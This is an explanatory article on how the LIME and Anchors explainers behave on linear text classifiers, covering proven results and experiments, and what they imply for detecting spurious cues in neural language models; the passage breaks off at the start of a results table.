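# Testing LIME and Anchors on linear text classifiers, and what the tests show about finding spurious cues in neural language models

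## How LIME and Anchors explain a text classifier, and why they are tested on linear models

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review or "spam" to an email. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on texts held out from training, but accuracy doesn't show which features of a text produce the label. LIME and Anchors are methods for identifying those features, one prediction at a time. Both delete or replace words in the text, run the classifier on the altered copies, and report the words that seem to matter. Researchers often test the two methods on linear classifiers, where they can read the weight of every word directly. Practitioners then use the methods on neural language models, which don't allow this. Success on linear classifiers may or may not be a good reason to trust the methods on neural models.

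### The auditor's problem

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of internet discussion posts. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts and would have passed an ordinary check, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of the texts containing it belonged to the atheism class.

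Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, 819 of each, and accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above chance. They made a second version after removing many of the unhelpful words by hand. It scored lower than the original on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so an auditor who relied on held-out accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier.

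"Posting" is a spurious cue, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task and may fail elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues mention another example, a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome the model had to predict.

The 99% figure is a fact about the data. Anyone can find it by counting words, without touching a model, and it does not follow that a particular classifier uses the word. Two classifiers with the same training data and the same accuracy may rely on different things. In the newsgroup data, taking out the headers did not cure the problem, because the classifier then picked up the names of people who posted often. A word count gives an auditor a list of suspects. To learn which of them a model actually uses, the auditor needs evidence about the model, and that is what a local explainer is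 supposed to supply. (A local explainer is a method that explains one prediction by how the model behaves on inputs close to that one.)

### Linear classifiers and neural language models

A linear text classifier adds up one weight per word and predicts a class from whether the sum passes a threshold. Usually it does not work on raw word counts but on TF-IDF values, which give more weight to words that are rare in the corpus. The TF-IDF value of a word is the number of times it occurs in the document, multiplied by its inverse document frequency:

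IDF = log((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1

Here N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 999 documents, a word that occurs in all of them has an IDF of 1, and a word that occurs in nine has an IDF of about 5.6 (with natural logarithms). Many implementations also divide all of a document's values by a common factor to make long and short texts comparable.

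The classifier multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by its weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the intercept, and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. Logistic regression, the most common type, also turns the total into a probability. Each product is that word's contribution to the total. Lopardo and Garreau (2022) point out in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* that these contributions rank the words of a document by importance without ambiguity.

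A neural language model has no such list of word weights. It is a network trained on very large amounts of text to predict words, and developers turn it into a classifier by training it further or giving it instructions in a prompt. BERT, a fairly small model from 2018, has roughly 340 million parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, but none of these parameters is the weight of a word. The network combines each word with the words around it through many layers, so the effect of "bad" on the output can depend on whether "not" comes before it.

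### What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses almost the same definition of faithfulness, and adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

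Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people whether an explanation looks right as a test of whether it reflects the model's reasons. People who don't understand the model can only judge whether the explanation is plausible, and anyone who understood the model well enough to judge more than that would not need the explanation. They also reject measuring how well users perform with the explanations, and give an invented example. Suppose an explainer highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that look better and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

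Spurious cues look implausible, so an explainer that favours sensible words would please its users but hide the cues an auditor is trying to find.

A test of faithfulness needs ground truth, which is an independently known set or ranking of the features the model uses, to score the explanation against. The main reason to test on linear models is that they provide this ground truth without extra work.

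"Faithful" has two senses here. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, which means that an explanation must correspond to how the model behaves near the input. This requirement concerns the model's outputs, and a simple model can match a complicated model's outputs near an input without working in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns the reasoning itself. The difference hardly matters for a linear classifier, because the weights are all of its reasoning, but it may matter a good deal for a language model.

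### LIME, step by step

LIME fits a simple model, called the surrogate, to the classifier's behaviour around one text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes what the default code does. The text could be a one-line film review such as "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification", which has fourteen words, thirteen of them distinct because "and" occurs twice.

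1. LIME draws a number of deletions at random, with every number from 1 to 13 equally likely. It then picks that many distinct words at random and removes them. If "and" is among them, both occurrences go.
2. It repeats this 5,000 times and runs the classifier on every copy, recording the probability of the class in question.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to its proximity to the original.
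4. It fits a linear regression that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word, with near copies counting for more.
5. It shows the user the largest coefficients, positive and negative.

The proximity weight depends only on the share of distinct words that LIME has deleted. If that share is t, the weight is

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²))

where 0.25 is the bandwidth, the setting that fixes how fast the weight falls off. (The code multiplies distances by 100 and so calls the same setting 25.) For the film review, a copy that lacks one word has a weight of 0.99, a copy that lacks seven has 0.44, and a copy with a single word left has 0.02. Since all numbers of deletions are equally likely, the average copy has lost seven of its thirteen words. The neighbourhood that LIME calls local therefore includes a great many texts that no one would write. Mardaoui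 and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and in one of their examples the coefficient of a word changes sign when the bandwidth changes.

LIME uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients. With 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, the penalty has almost no effect, and Mardaoui and Garreau ignore it in their analysis. The selection of words for display matters more to the reader. According to LIME's documentation, the default for up to six words is to add them to the model one by one. For longer lists, the code fits all the words and keeps those with the highest weights. The code also returns a measure of how well the surrogate fits the classifier's outputs. This measure is worth checking because Ribeiro and colleagues admit that there may be no faithful linear surrogate where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

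By default, LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, which makes sense if the classifier ignores word order. For neural networks, users often switch to a setting that treats every position in the text separately, so that the first "and" and the second can receive different coefficients. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME, uses this setting by default while keeping the 5,000 samples and the bandwidth of 25. So does ferret's code, an explanation library that runs LIME on the model's own word pieces.

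### Anchors, step by step

The same three researchers proposed Anchors two years later because they saw a weakness in LIME, whose list of coefficients does not tell the user which other texts it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a neural network that rates "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME assigns "not" a positive influence there, and a user who assumes it has the same influence in a sentence with "not good" will predict the model's behaviour wrongly.

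An anchor is a short set of words whose presence keeps the prediction the same with high probability, even when the rest of the text changes. In the example just given, the anchor is "not" together with "bad". An anchor's precision is the share of perturbed texts containing its words that receive the original prediction, and the usual threshold is 0.95. Its coverage is the share of texts in the corpus that contain all its words. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) gives the anchor "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" for a positive restaurant review, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

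The whole text is always a valid anchor, with perfect precision and next to no coverage. The aim is therefore the anchor with the largest coverage among those that reach the threshold. Checking every subset of words is out of the question for any text of normal length, so Anchors builds its rule from the bottom up:

1. It starts from the empty rule, which applies to every text.
2. It forms one candidate for each word that it could add.
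3. It estimates the precision of the candidates by running the classifier on perturbed texts that keep the candidate's words.
4. It keeps the best candidate. If that one clears the threshold with enough statistical confidence, the search can stop. Otherwise it adds another word.

Estimating precision takes the most computation, since each estimate needs many runs of the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a bandit problem, in which the goal is to find the best of several slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, each perturbed text is a pull, and a pull wins if the prediction stays the same. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest estimated precision and the rival with the highest upper confidence bound, and draws one more text for each, so promising candidates get most of the samples. It stops when the rival's upper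 bound is less than 0.1 above the leader's lower bound.

A search that keeps one candidate at a time cannot undo an early mistake. The published version keeps ten, a procedure called beam search, and returns the rule with the highest coverage it finds. But the Anchors code in Alibi, an open-source library, by default keeps one candidate and stops at the first rule that qualifies, according to Seldon's documentation, *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*. Lopardo and colleagues describe the original authors' code as minimising the length of the anchor instead of maximising coverage, on the grounds that short rules tend to apply to more texts.

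The paper and the code also differ in how they perturb a text. In the 2018 paper, Anchors replaces words outside the anchor with random words of the same part of speech, favoring similar words so that the result still reads like a sentence. The default code replaces them with the placeholder UNK, for "unknown". Lopardo and colleagues prove that this sampling is equivalent to replacing each word outside the anchor independently with probability 1/2. One "and" can therefore be replaced while another stays, whereas LIME by default removes every occurrence of a word together. For a TF-IDF classifier, replacing a word with UNK has the same effect as deleting it, because UNK is not in the vocabulary and has no weight. A language model, however, receives UNK as part of its input.

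Alibi's documentation lists another option, in which a language model fills the gaps. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* runs all the options on the film review above. The classifier, a logistic regression on plain word counts with 76% test accuracy, labels the review negative.

| How Anchors replaces the other words | Anchor | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| UNK | flashy | 0.99 |
| Similar words | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
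| Similar words, restricted to the closest 20 | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| Language model, all gaps at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| Language model, one gap at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

The classifier and its weights were the same in every row. Some of the variation may be chance, since the search is random and the page shows one run of each. But substitute words should also make anchors longer, because each brings its own weight to the linear score, while UNK adds nothing. One of the language model's rewrites called the film "deeply enjoyable", and the label flipped to positive. More words must be fixed to prevent such flips. An anchor therefore describes a classifier together with a way of perturbing texts. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the results of LIME and its relatives also have meaning only relative to their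 assumptions, including the choice of perturbations, and that studies should report those assumptions.

### Contributions and sufficient conditions

LIME and Anchors both highlight a few words, but the highlights mean different things. Lopardo and Garreau showed this by running both methods on one review, using a logistic model whose weights they had set by hand to +5 for "good", −1 for "love" and zero for everything else. LIME gave non-zero coefficients to "good" and "love", while Anchors returned only "good".

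If the intercept is zero and both words have a TF-IDF value of 1, the model's probability of a positive review is 0.98 with both words present, 0.99 with only "good", 0.27 with only "love", and 0.50 with neither. Anchors looks for the smallest set of words that holds the label fixed. The label is always positive while "good" is in the text, so {good} has a precision of 1. With nothing held fixed, "good" stays in the text half the time and the precision is 0.5. Anchors therefore returns {good} and leaves out "love".

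LIME fits one number per word to the same four probabilities. Deleting "love" raises the probability by 0.01 if "good" is present and by 0.23 if it is not. The regression combines these two effects into one coefficient. With the default proximity weights, the coefficients are near 0.6 for "good" and −0.1 for "love". A LIME coefficient is therefore a kind of average over copies of the text in which many other words are missing too. It does not measure the effect of removing only that word from the original text, which for "love" would raise the probability by 0.01.

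LIME reports how much each word pushes the output, on average, and in which direction, while Anchors reports a set of words that is enough to secure the label. Either can mislead an auditor. Lopardo and Garreau also built a rule-based classifier that predicts "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gives weight to all of them and most to "good". Anchors returns only "good", as it would for a classifier that checks for nothing else. If "not" and "bad" had been the spurious part of the model, the anchor for this review would not have shown it, so a word's absence from an anchor is weak evidence that the model ignores that word.

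Anchors has its own advantage when words work together, as in "not bad", because a rule can include the combination, while LIME gives each word a separate coefficient. This advantage shrinks near the boundary between two classes, where almost any change flips the label and the anchor has to be long. Ribeiro and colleagues show an income prediction with a probability of 0.57 whose anchor includes nine of the person's twelve attributes. They concede that LIME may be better in such cases.

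### From known weights to unknown reasons

Mardaoui and Garreau observe that if a simple model depends on the presence of a given word, an explainer should give that word a high weight. They write that using an explainer without such a guarantee on far more complex models "seems like a risky bet". Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) argue in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to make sure that an explainer behaves as expected on a cutting-edge model, but that researchers can at least make sure it works on simple models that are already interpretable.

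Under this modest claim, the linear model is a screening test, and an explainer that fails it should not be used on other models. Researchers have applied the test in two ways. Some prove theorems about what LIME and Anchors return on linear models, and others measure how many of the truly important words the explainers recover. The original LIME paper took the second approach. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any text, then checked how many of those words LIME found. Because the share was high, they concluded "that LIME explanations are faithful to the models".

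The models in that sentence are the small transparent ones. An auditor with a neural language model needs a stronger conclusion, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. On a linear text classifier, where researchers know the weights, the explainer recovers the words that matter.
2. The explainer uses nothing but the inputs and outputs of a model, so the same procedure runs on a neural language model.
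3. Therefore the words it reports for a language model are the words that model relies on, and if the model uses a spurious cue, the cue will be among them.

The argument is attractive because both methods were promoted from the start as able to explain any classifier. But a method that runs on any model may not explain every model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and even inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. If they are right, a good score on a linear classifier measures faithfulness only in that setting, and applying it to a language model is an extrapolation.

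How far results on linear classifiers extend to language models depends on what made the linear case easy. Jacovi and Goldberg note that explanations which score each part of an input separately assume that the parts contribute independently. This is true by construction in a classifier that adds up fixed word weights. In a language model, it may be roughly true for some texts and badly false for others, and the score from the linear test doesn't indicate which.

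## What has been proved about the explainers on linear classifiers

The case for using LIME and Anchors on language models starts from the premise that they find the words that matter in linear classifiers, where researchers know the weights. Damien Garreau, a researcher at the Université Côte d'Azur, and several co-authors have tried to prove this premise, and their theorems mostly support it. But each theorem describes a simplified version of LIME or Anchors, and an explanation that is correct by the theorems' standards can still leave out a spurious cue that the classifier uses.

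### Where LIME's coefficients settle

LIME deletes words at random from copies of a text, so two runs on the same text give slightly different coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that these differences shrink as the number of copies grows, provided the classifier works on TF-IDF values and its output has an upper and a lower limit, as a probability does. For each such classifier, text and choice of settings, there is a fixed vector with one number per distinct word. With enough copies, LIME's coefficients come as close to this vector as desired, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The theorem covers the full set of coefficients but not the step in which LIME selects a few words for display, so it does not guarantee that the short list a user sees is stable.

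The theorem guarantees nothing about LIME in ordinary use, because it applies only when LIME draws far more copies of the text than its usual 5,000. The number of copies that the proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by 512. It also grows with exp(10/ν²), where ν is the bandwidth. For a text with 30 distinct words, the default bandwidth of 0.25, and an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula gives more than 10⁹⁵ copies.

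LIME almost certainly needs far fewer copies than the proof requires. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that they made the bound much looser in one step, where they replace a sum over all the words by its last term. They also ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a restaurant review with 29 distinct words, and the coefficients clustered around the predicted values. A review with 52 distinct words gave equally good results, and the coefficients varied wildly only when they cut the number of copies to 50. This is good evidence that LIME's coefficients are stable on models like these, but at 5,000 copies the evidence is experimental.

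### The explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations

Stable coefficients could still be wrong. The most useful property of the fixed vector is that it is linear in the model. If a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, its LIME coefficients are the sum of the coefficients LIME would give each function alone.

This is because LIME's regression computes the coefficients by multiplying the recorded outputs by a matrix that depends only on the deletions and the proximity weights. Adding two sets of outputs therefore adds the two sets of coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed this with two random forests, models that average many decision trees. The explanation of the combined model matched the sum of the separate explanations, apart from sampling noise.

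This helps an auditor. Suppose the output is the sum of a sensible part, which responds to words like "great", and a spurious part, which responds to a cue. LIME's explanation then includes everything it would have reported about the spurious part alone. The cue can disappear from the explanation only if the sensible part gives the same word a coefficient of similar size and opposite sign.

However, the output that LIME receives has to be the sum of the words' contributions. For a logistic regression, LIME normally receives the probability instead, which is a nonlinear function of that sum.

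### Weight times TF-IDF

Because of linearity, Mardaoui and Garreau can treat a linear model one word at a time. They take a model whose output is the TF-IDF value of a single word and work out what LIME reports. That word gets about 1.36 times its TF-IDF value, and every other word gets about zero. For a linear model with many weights, the result is

LIME coefficient ≈ 1.36 × weight × TF-IDF value

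Each word contributes its weight times its TF-IDF value to the total. LIME therefore ranks the words as the model does, and the factor of 1.36 doesn't change the ranking.

The factor comes from normalisation. In this analysis, each document's TF-IDF values are divided by the length of its vector (the square root of the sum of the squared values). When LIME deletes words, the vector gets shorter and the values of the remaining words rise. In copies that keep a given word, the deletions remove on average a third of the sum of squares, so the word's value rises by a factor of about 1.22. In copies that keep two given words, the deletions remove on average a quarter, and the factor is about 1.15. The regression combines these factors as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, which is 1.36.

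Without normalisation, the total is a constant plus a fixed amount for each word present, which is exactly the form of LIME's surrogate. The regression therefore recovers every contribution at any bandwidth, apart from the tiny effect of the ridge penalty. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because LIME is fitting a linear model to a linear model.

The formula with 1.36 needs four assumptions:

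- *A very large bandwidth.* All copies then count equally, however many words they have lost. The default of 0.25 is not large in this sense, but the formula matched the experiments at that setting anyway. At 0.05 it overestimated the size of the coefficients.
- *Many distinct words.* The proof drops terms that shrink in proportion to the number of words, so the formula is less reliable for a one-line review than for a page of text.
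- *No dominant word.* No single word may supply a large share of the sum of squares. A rare token that occurs many times in one document can break this assumption, and some spurious cues are tokens of that kind.
- *A linear output.* The formula describes the total and not the probability that a logistic regression computes from it.

Outside these conditions the bandwidth matters more. In Mardaoui and Garreau's example, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the user's choice of bandwidth determines whether the word appears to count for or against the predicted class.

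An auditor would also like to know that the model uses any word with a large coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that LIME for text gives a coefficient of zero to a word the model ignores, and their own formula for if-then rules yields a counterexample. Suppose the text is "very good food" and the rule outputs 1 if "very" and "good" are both present and 0 otherwise. With the default bandwidth, the fixed vector has 0.59 for "very", 0.59 for "good" and −0.18 for "food". The rule ignores "food", but a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce an all-or-nothing rule, and the regression uses "food" to reduce its errors. Such false coefficients become small in longer texts, and they cannot arise for a linear total without normalisation, because there is then no mismatch between the surrogate and the model.

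### Anchors as a series of coin flips

To make each copy of a text, Anchors by default replaces each word outside the anchor independently with probability 1/2. If k positions lie outside the anchor, there are 2ᵏ equally likely copies, and the anchor's precision is the share of them that keep the original label. For a short text, one can count them by hand.

The search for the best anchor is harder to analyse, so Lopardo and colleagues replace it with an exhaustive version:

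1. Compute the precision of every non-empty set of positions in the text.
2. Keep the sets with a precision of at least 0.95.
3. Of these, keep the shortest.
4. Of these, keep the most precise, and draw one at random if several are tied.

The default code searches only some of the candidates and estimates their precision, so it does not apply the fourth step. To justify studying the exhaustive version, Lopardo and colleagues prove that errors in precision do not change the chosen anchor if they stay below 0.0125 for all candidates at once, the anchor's precision is at least 0.9875, and no rival of the same length exceeds 0.9625. By their formula, keeping the errors that small with 95% confidence for a 30-word text takes roughly 78,000 copies per candidate, and there are about a billion candidates.

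Nobody runs Anchors like that, so how well the theorems describe the code must again be tested by experiment. Lopardo and colleagues compared the anchors from the default code with those from an exhaustive search that used estimated precision. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of words two anchors share divided by the number of words that occur in either. For logistic regression, the average similarity was 0.90 on restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, and 0.71 on Yelp reviews, which average 133. Theorems about the exhaustive version are therefore a better guide to the default code's behavior on short texts than on long ones.

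One of the theorems is the guarantee that LIME lacks: the exhaustive version leaves out words that the classifier ignores. If an anchor contained such a word, one could drop it without changing the precision, and the shorter anchor would win. (The argument fails when the anchor consists of that word alone. If the label survives every possible replacement, all one-word anchors have a precision of 1, and the random draw can land on an ignored word.)

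The default code does not have this property. Lopardo and colleagues ran it 100 times on a logistic model that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, and "indie" still appeared in four anchors. They attribute this to the approximate search and call the result misleading for the user. The error would give an auditor a false alarm, but running the explainer a few more times would usually expose it.

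### A word that vanishes at its fifth occurrence

Omissions are worse than false alarms for someone looking for a cue. The clearest example of an omission comes from a simple rule rather than a linear model. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. But Lopardo and colleagues prove that Anchors omits "very" when it occurs five or more times and "good" occurs once.

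The reason is that Anchors flips a separate coin for each occurrence. With only "good" fixed, the label changes only if all occurrences of "very" disappear from the same copy. If "very" occurs m times, this happens with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the precision of {good} is 1 − 1/2ᵐ:

| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of {good} | Anchor at a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | very, good |
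| 2 | 0.750 | very, good |
| 3 | 0.875 | very, good |
| 4 | 0.938 | very, good |
| 5 | 0.969 | good |

The classifier is the same in every row, and its prediction depends on "very" as much in the last row as in the first. The default code behaves as the theorem predicts. Over 100 runs, "very" was usually in the anchor when it occurred four times and usually absent when it occurred five. A stricter threshold of 0.99 only delays the effect, and "very" drops out of the anchor when it occurs seven times.

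If a rule requires several words, Anchors first drops the ones that occur most often. It can drop more than one only if the probability that they all survive in a copy meets the threshold. Two required words with five occurrences each both survive in only 93.8% of copies, so at a threshold of 0.95 Anchors can drop one of them but not both.

Counts of this size are common in longer documents. In the Yelp sample that Lopardo and colleagues used, one word occurred 75 times in a single review. A spurious cue, such as a name in a discussion thread or a piece of markup, could easily repeat in the same way. LIME avoids this problem by default because it deletes all occurrences of a word together. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives "very" and "good" each a coefficient about 0.5 higher than the ignored words when the text is long and the bandwidth is large, however often "very" occurs.

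### Which words Anchors chooses for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the total of a perturbed copy is the intercept plus the contributions of the words that survive. Each occurrence outside the anchor is in or out according to its own coin. A sum of many independent terms tends to follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so one can estimate the precision from the mean and the spread of the total:

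mean = intercept + contributions of the fixed occurrences + half the contributions of the others

variance = one quarter of the sum of the squared contributions of the others

precision ≈ Φ(mean / √variance)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Lopardo and colleagues prove a limit on the error of this approximation. The proof requires that every word in the text has a non-zero weight and that the anchor covers at most half of the text. The second condition is a minor restriction, since a longer anchor would hardly explain anything. The first is more restrictive because it excludes models that ignore some words.

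The proven limit on the error is weak. In the best case, where all words contribute equally and occur equally often, the error is at most 7.15/√d for a text with d distinct words. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so this limit is uninformative for texts with fewer than 52 distinct words. It falls below 0.05 only for texts with more than 20,000. If the largest contribution per occurrence is ten times the smallest, the limit is a thousand times higher. In simulations, the approximation was much better than the theorem guarantees, even for short texts.

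Lopardo and colleagues use this approximation in place of the exact precision to determine which words the exhaustive version of Anchors selects. This version uses only words that push towards the predicted class. It starts with the word that has the highest product of weight and IDF, fixes its occurrences one by one, then moves on to the next word, and stops when the precision reaches 0.95. Lopardo and colleagues call this reassuring.

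The result requires the intercept to be no lower than minus half the total of the original text, which means the text must score well above the classifier's threshold. The average copy then has a positive total, and fixing a strong word increases precision by raising the mean and reducing the spread. If the average copy's total were below zero, a smaller spread would lower the precision, and the strongest word might not be the best choice.

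The product that Anchors uses to order words leaves out how often a word occurs in the text. LIME's formula includes this count because it uses the full TF-IDF value. The two explainers can therefore rank the words of the same linear classifier differently, and both rankings are consistent with the theorems.

Because of this difference, Anchors can miss a cue that LIME finds. Suppose a text contains a spurious word ten times, each occurrence adding 0.8 to the total, and "great" once, adding 1.2. The intercept is −1 and no other word has any weight. The cue supplies 8 of the 9.2 points in favour of the positive class. If Anchors fixes "great", the total is at least 0.2 in every copy, so the precision is 1. If it fixes one occurrence of the cue, the label changes only when all the other occurrences and "great" are removed, which is one case in 1,024, so the precision is just below 1. The exhaustive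 version of Anchors therefore returns {great}. LIME, applied to the total, gives the cue a coefficient of 8 and "great" a coefficient of 1.2.

### An example with four words

Repetition is not necessary for a cue to go missing. Take a text with four words that occur once each, "cue", "great", "slow" and "food", where "cue" stands for some spurious word. Their contributions are 3, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the intercept is −1. The total is 3.5, so the classifier predicts the positive class. There are sixteen possible copies, with these totals:

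| | Neither "slow" nor "food" | "food" only | "slow" only | "slow" and "food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cue" and "great" | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| "cue" but not "great" | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "great" but not "cue" | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither "cue" nor "great" | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

The anchor {cue} applies to the first two rows. All eight totals are positive, so its precision is 1. The anchor {great} applies to the first and third rows, where one of the eight totals is exactly zero. The classifier predicts the positive class only above zero, so the precision is 7/8, or 0.875. The same calculation gives {food} a precision of 0.75 and {slow} a precision of 0.625. Only {cue} reaches the threshold of 0.95, so Anchors returns it, and an auditor would see only the spurious word.

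Now suppose the contribution of "cue" is 2.5 and that of "great" is 3, with everything else unchanged. The lowest total with "cue" fixed is 0.5, when "great" and "food" are removed and "slow" remains. The lowest total with "great" fixed is 1. Both anchors now have a precision of 1.

| Anchor | Exact precision, first version | Normal approximation | Exact precision, second version | Normal approximation |
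|---|---|---|---|---|
| cue | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.96 |
| great | 0.875 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.99 |
| food | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| slow | 0.625 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

With exact precision, {cue} and {great} tie, and the exhaustive version picks one at random, so it misses the cue half the time. With the normal approximation, it always chooses {great}, because "great" has the larger contribution. The default code may return either. Anchors is working correctly in all three cases. The label does stay positive as long as the text contains "great", but the classifier also relies on the cue, which would keep the label positive if "great" were missing. An anchor can express only one of these facts, and running Anchors with more samples would not change that.

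This situation is probably common, because a spurious cue predicts the label in the training data and so tends to occur in texts that also contain real evidence for that label. That evidence alone is often enough for an anchor. The cue is more likely to appear in the anchor when the rest of the text is weak evidence for the label or supports the opposite one, as in the first version, where "great" alone could not quite outweigh "slow". An auditor who uses Anchors should therefore include texts of that kind.

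LIME does better on the second version. If it receives the probability from a logistic regression and uses the default bandwidth, its coefficients settle near 0.36 for "great", 0.28 for "cue", 0.06 for "food" and −0.06 for "slow". LIME correctly ranks the cue second, but it gives "slow" and "food" coefficients of about the same size, although "slow" contributes twice as much to the total. This happens even though the underlying classifier is exactly linear, because LIME is explaining the probability, which flattens out near 1.

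### The least an explainer should get right

The argument for proving these theorems about simple models is that an explainer should at least get those right. How an explainer produces its output can be as unclear to the user as the prediction itself, and a model with known weights is one of the few cases where anyone can check the explanation. Lopardo and colleagues describe theoretical guarantees as a sanity check, and add that they make it possible to compare explainers without relying on experiments alone.

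Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave an early example of an error this check can catch. They studied the version of LIME for tables of numbers, which sorts each feature into a few ranges before fitting its surrogate. Their model was ten times the first feature minus ten times the second, and it ignored eight others. With a bandwidth of 1, LIME gave the two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally to the model. Changing only the bandwidth, to 0.53, reduced the second feature's coefficient to zero, so the feature disappeared from the explanation.

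Garreau and von Luxburg guess that such behaviour "will only worsen" for more complicated models. They also defend the restriction to linear models by arguing that LIME gives little weight to distant samples if the bandwidth is small, so the model only has to be roughly linear near the input. That defence is weaker for text, where the default settings include many copies of the input that have lost half their words or more.

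An explainer that fails on a linear model will plausibly fail on a neural network too, which is enough to justify using the linear check to reject explainers. The linear case has little importance in itself, but the cause of a fault there usually remains when the model changes. Anchors flips a coin for each occurrence of a word whatever classifier it is explaining, so a repeated word can drop out of the anchor for a neural network too. Success on a linear model gives no similar reason to expect success on a neural network, because LIME's success on a linear model depends on its surrogate also being linear.

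It is also unclear what counts as explaining a linear classifier correctly. The theorems measure LIME against weight times TF-IDF and Anchors against weight times IDF, and the authors consider both results meaningful. By the second standard, {great} is a correct anchor even for a classifier that gets most of its evidence from a spurious word. Anchors can therefore fully meet that standard without showing an auditor the spurious cue they need to see.

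## How well the explainers recover known word weights

The theorems describe simplified versions of LIME and Anchors, so they don't show how well the standard code performs on classifiers trained on real reviews. Researchers have measured this by training models whose word weights they can see, then comparing the words each explainer picks with the words the model relies on most. LIME does very well in these tests and Anchors does much worse. But researchers disagree about what the correct answer is, even for a linear model, and part of the gap comes from how they score the two methods.

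### The 2016 recall test

Ribeiro and colleagues included a test of this kind in the paper that introduced LIME. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, with 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. On each set they trained a logistic regression and a decision tree, which predicts the label through a series of yes-or-no questions about the words in the review. They limited both models to at most ten words for any one review and treated those words as the ground truth. Each explainer listed ten words per review and was scored on recall, the share of the model's words that appeared in its list.

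LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with three simpler methods:

- *Random* picks ten words by chance.
- *Greedy* removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the label changes or it has removed ten.
- *Parzen* builds an approximation of the classifier over the whole dataset and picks the words with the steepest gradients in it.

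Parzen's recall was low. Greedy did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression and much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word from a tree's input often doesn't change the prediction. Under the rule that requires "good", or both "not" and "bad", a review with all three words keeps its label whichever one is deleted, so a method that deletes one word at a time can't identify the words that matter. LIME deletes many words at once, and some of these deletions do change the label.

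The scoring was generous, though, because recall doesn't penalize wrong words. If the model uses four words and LIME lists ten, LIME can score 100% even though the model ignores six of the ten. Recall also doesn't depend on the order of the listed words or on whether they count for or against the label. Ribeiro and colleagues also drew 15,000 copies of each review, three times the usual number, and tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation.

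### Overlap with the model's top words

Lopardo and Garreau used a stricter score. They ranked the words in each review by their contribution to a logistic regression (weight times TF-IDF value), then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the top-ranked words and the explainer's words, averaged over reviews. Two lists of three words that share two words score 0.5.

Anchors vary in length, so Lopardo and Garreau used the length of each anchor to decide how many words to compare. If Anchors returned two words for a review, they compared those words and LIME's top two with the model's top two. They used restaurant reviews, Yelp reviews and IMDB film reviews, and explained only positive predictions.

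| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
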